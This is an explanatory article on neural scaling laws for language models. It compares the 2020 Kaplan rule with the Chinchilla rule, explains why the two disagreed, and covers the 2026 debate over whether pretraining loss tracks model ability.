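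At least one of the laws must fail at or before this point. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the point might mark the best performance Transformers can reach on language, because by then the models would have extracted all the reliable information in the text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Nothing in the calculation requires this, since two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, however unpredictable language is.

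Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues offered a less dramatic explanation, based on image models. As these models grew, their learning curves came closer to the limit set by the data law. A large enough model might learn nearly everything it can from a text in one pass. Beyond that size, the loss would fall at the slower rate given by the data law, and the best split of compute between model size and data might shift toward data.

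In *the scaling inconsistency*, the blogger nostalgebraist connected this explanation to the 10% rule. The advice to enlarge the model works only while a single pass through the data leaves a lot unlearned. Once one pass brings the loss to within 10% of the converged loss, stopping at 10% would leave some of the data unused, and further progress requires more text. On nostalgebraist's reading, the largest GPT-3 model was already close to this limit. However, Henighan and colleagues could only estimate the limit for GPT-3, because its training text and context length differed from those used to fit the data law.

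### GPT-3

OpenAI applied the advice within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The researchers wrote that Kaplan and others' analysis had led them to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical." Kaplan and McCandlish helped choose the model and data sizes. Because the earlier paper had found that a model's shape matters little, the researchers chose depth and width partly to suit the hardware.

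A smaller version of GPT-3 used about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, but had more parameters and processed fewer tokens. RoBERTa-Large used 49 PF-days to train 355 million parameters on 2 trillion tokens, while the GPT-3 model used 55 PF-days to train 2.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

The full GPT-3 also trained on 300 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,640 PF-days, which matches Brown and colleagues' published figure. The table below compares GPT-3 with the 2020 rule's two recommendations for that budget. These recommendations are new calculations and appear in neither paper. They depend on the batch size because C in the rule is the minimum compute.

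| | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule, critical batch size (about 12 million tokens) | 312 billion | 168 billion |
| 2020 rule, GPT-3's batch size (3.2 million tokens) | 443 billion | 118 billion |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion |

GPT-3 therefore had about half the parameters that the rule recommended and trained on about twice the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware limits often lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than the rule advises. The calculation also extends the rule far beyond its evidence, to about 270 times the compute of a standard 2020 run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the batch-size adjustment, the original fit would have given about 2.2 trillion parameters and 24 billion tokens. The Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), later concluded that large models need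 many more tokens than the 2020 rule advised.

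## Did the findings hold up?

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the 2020 advice on dividing compute with a new rule in the Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They agreed with Kaplan and colleagues that developers should stop training large models well before convergence. But they found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, whereas the 2020 rule put most new compute into parameters.

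### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and adjusted the learning-rate schedule to each length. For each of 1,500 compute budgets, they then looked up the run with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
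2. They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small or too large did worse, so the losses formed a valley, and a fitted parabola located its lowest point. The best size grew as C^0.49.
3. They fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs, which gave C^0.46.

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

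where E is the irreducible loss and the other terms are the penalties for a limited model and limited text. With compute fixed, making the model 1% larger lowers the first penalty by α% and raises the second by about β%. The best size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.5 when α and β are equal. Hoffmann and colleagues found values of 0.34 and 0.28. In the 2020 learning-curve formula, the corresponding exponents were 0.077 and 0.76, so the best use of new compute was nearly always a larger model. The research group Epoch AI later refitted the Chinchilla formula to correct small errors, and its constants give C^0.51, according to Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*.

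The two rules give very different advice as budgets grow:

| Increase in compute | Parameters, 2020 rule | Tokens, 2020 rule | Parameters, Chinchilla | Tokens, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of tokens per parameter stays at about 20. A model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens, and a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should train on 3.7 trillion. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter.

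Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also takes about a quarter as much compute to run.

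The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the method that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same training text. DeepMind had only these two models to compare at that scale. The 400 smaller runs are better evidence for the rule, and the researchers got similar results on two other datasets, one of web text and one of computer code.

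The figures below estimate how much compute the 2020 rule wasted. They use the refitted formula to compare each split with the best split that reaches the same loss, and they are new calculations from the published constants.

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.0 times |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 times |
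| 2020 rule at GPT-3's budget | 312 billion | 168 billion | 2.9 times |
| 2020 rule at 10^26 operations | 21 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 17 times |

The last row extends both rules far beyond their evidence. The differences in loss are small. At GPT-3's compute budget, the 2020 split raises the loss by less than 0.04 nats. But loss falls so slowly with compute at this scale that recovering even 0.04 nats takes a lot more compute.

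### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had measured losses partway through long runs, while the learning rate was still high, so they underestimated how well short runs could perform. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million.

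Porian and colleagues tested the explanation in more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first copied the main features of the 2020 set-up, then corrected them one at a time. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each step, on two collections of web text.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020, without the batch-size adjustment | 0.86 | 0.84 |
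| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, out of their counts of model size and compute. That layer accounts for about 10% of the operations in Porian's larger models but about 90% in the smallest.

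In the 2020 runs, the learning rate rose during a warmup of 3,000 steps, which used 1.57 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. Small models would have done best with about that many tokens or fewer, so they had to train for longer than they should have just to get past the warmup. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need a lot of text, and once past the warmup the best number of tokens grew only slowly. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to as many tokens as the model had parameters.

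Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the decay as the fix. This lowered the loss considerably but moved the exponent for the best split by only 0.03. In the final step, Porian and colleagues removed the decay and still got the Chinchilla exponent.

That correction dealt with the batch size. At 524,288 tokens per batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with a setting that controls how long the optimizer averages over past steps. On RefinedWeb, the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 in their copy of the 2020 set-up, and from 14 to 16 after all the corrections.

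They tuned these settings on small models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, which could bias the results toward the Chinchilla ratio. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, partly because the same settings worked on the second dataset.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They started from the Chinchilla formula and asked what exponent Kaplan and colleagues would have found if the formula were true. For models shaped like those in the Chinchilla study, they estimated that

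total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N, as in 2020, leaves out the embeddings.

| N | Embedding parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 5.7 million |
| 10 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| 100 million | 22 million | 122 million |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 1.05 billion |

Suppose the best use of a larger compute budget is to train a model with 3.5 times the total parameters on 3.5 times the tokens. Total compute then grows about 12 times, so model size scales with compute to the power 0.5. But if the model starts with 1 million non-embedding parameters (N), N grows tenfold and compute without embeddings grows 35 times, so the exponent appears to be 0.65.

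A second effect further raises the estimated growth rate of the best model size. Raising N by 1% in the 1-million-parameter model raises the total parameter count by only 0.45%, so the loss falls less than it would in a large model. The 2020 method of counting parameters therefore selects models that are too small at small budgets, which makes the best size seem to grow faster as the budget increases.

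Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across the range of sizes in the 2020 paper and got exponents of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's. They also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

The two explanations overlap because the last layer of the 2020 models reused the embedding parameters, so leaving out the embeddings and leaving out the last layer were largely the same omission. But Porian and colleagues explain the original exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song explain 0.73, the exponent after Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted for batch size. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they corrected only the optimizer tuning, so the long warmup and the incomplete count account for most of the difference between the published 2020 rule and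 Chinchilla's. Pearce and Song probably overstate the effect of the incomplete count, because they did not examine the warmup and their simulation included models as small as 790 parameters, where omitting embeddings matters most.

Kaplan and colleagues foresaw some of this. Their caveats included optimizer settings they might have failed to tune and learning rates that might be wrong for short runs. They also warned that their compute estimate left out the comparisons between tokens, but this warning did not cover the last layer. They did not list the length of the warmup as a caveat, although Porian and colleagues point out that one of the 2020 paper's graphs shows the best number of steps near or below 3,000 for many budgets.

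Later estimates still vary. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues, who got 0.52 on the same collection, suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. Another group found that its models did best with more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's rule suggests.

### The exponents for loss

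The studies also seem to disagree about how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended an exponent of 0.050, while the original Chinchilla formula implies about 0.15 and the refitted one 0.178. But the 2020 exponent describes the whole loss, and the others describe only the part above the irreducible loss. The refitted formula gives these values for the best split at each budget:

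| Compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Whole loss | Fall in whole loss from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.67 | 3.49 | 0.085% |
| 10^20 | 0.74 | 2.55 | 0.051% |
| 10^22 | 0.32 | 2.14 | 0.027% |
| 10^24 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 0.013% |

The reducible loss falls by 0.178% in every row. At 10^20 operations, which is close to 1 PF-day and within the range of the 2020 experiments, the whole loss falls at almost exactly the 2020 rate. The 2020 law therefore described the range it covered well, but it overestimates how fast the loss falls at larger budgets.

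The paper's curve of loss against compute held up partly by luck. Porian and colleagues found that the long warmup and large batches had made the small models' losses too high, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count had made their compute too low. The two errors nearly canceled, so the curve from the 2020 set-up closely matched the one from the corrected set-up.

### Running costs and scarce data

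The Chinchilla rule minimizes only the compute used for training. A developer who expects many users also has to consider the compute needed to run the model, which is about 2 operations per parameter for each token. With Gopher's training compute, the refitted formula gives a best model size of 67 billion parameters. A model half that size could reach the same loss with 2.5 times the text and 26% more training compute. It would need half as much compute to run, and the savings would offset the additional training compute after about 2 trillion tokens.

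Many developers have trained models on far more tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model with 32.8 billion parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 1,100 per parameter.

A shortage of text has the opposite effect. If a developer has used all the suitable text, a larger model is one of the few remaining ways to turn compute into lower loss, and Baron and others argued in 2026 that scarce data favors larger models. Researchers are also still revising the form of the law. The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for size and data, while the 2020 formula combined them inside a single bracket. In August 2026, a formula called "Skaling" restored part of the 2020 form.

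### Does lower loss mean more ability?

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss makes a model better at useful tasks. Chinchilla's exam results suggested that it does, and in late 2026 two companies released data on many more models.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The losses measure pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which none of them had trained on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that better prediction is the main source of new abilities.

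METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

The reasons are uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that a change of tokenizer and the small test sample might have distorted the curve. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once.

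None of this tests the 2020 law, because the graph plots loss against release dates, while the law relates loss to compute. A newer model may have had better text or a better design as well as more compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Using simple benchmarks, they estimated that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and that better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wanted OpenAI's graph redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would come closer to testing the law.

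Pachocki proposed using loss to set shared limits on AI development. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss alone was a poor basis for such limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practice tasks such as solving problems and writing code and are rewarded for good results.

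His examples include four OpenAI models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the scores below, which come from Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. The losses come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Loss (nats) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, and o3 outscores GPT-4.5 despite a higher loss. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, largely through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models, and of those two, the one with the lower loss scores higher.

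Anthropic's models follow a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage. Their losses can't be compared with OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own code and splits text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. For example, two models that give a text the same probability could have losses of 0.90 and 0.75 if one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120.

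Ability scores have also not sped up the way OpenAI's loss has. On December 5, METR hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported. Loss is measured one token at a time, so it would not capture such a difference. METR's note had received less review than its usual reports.
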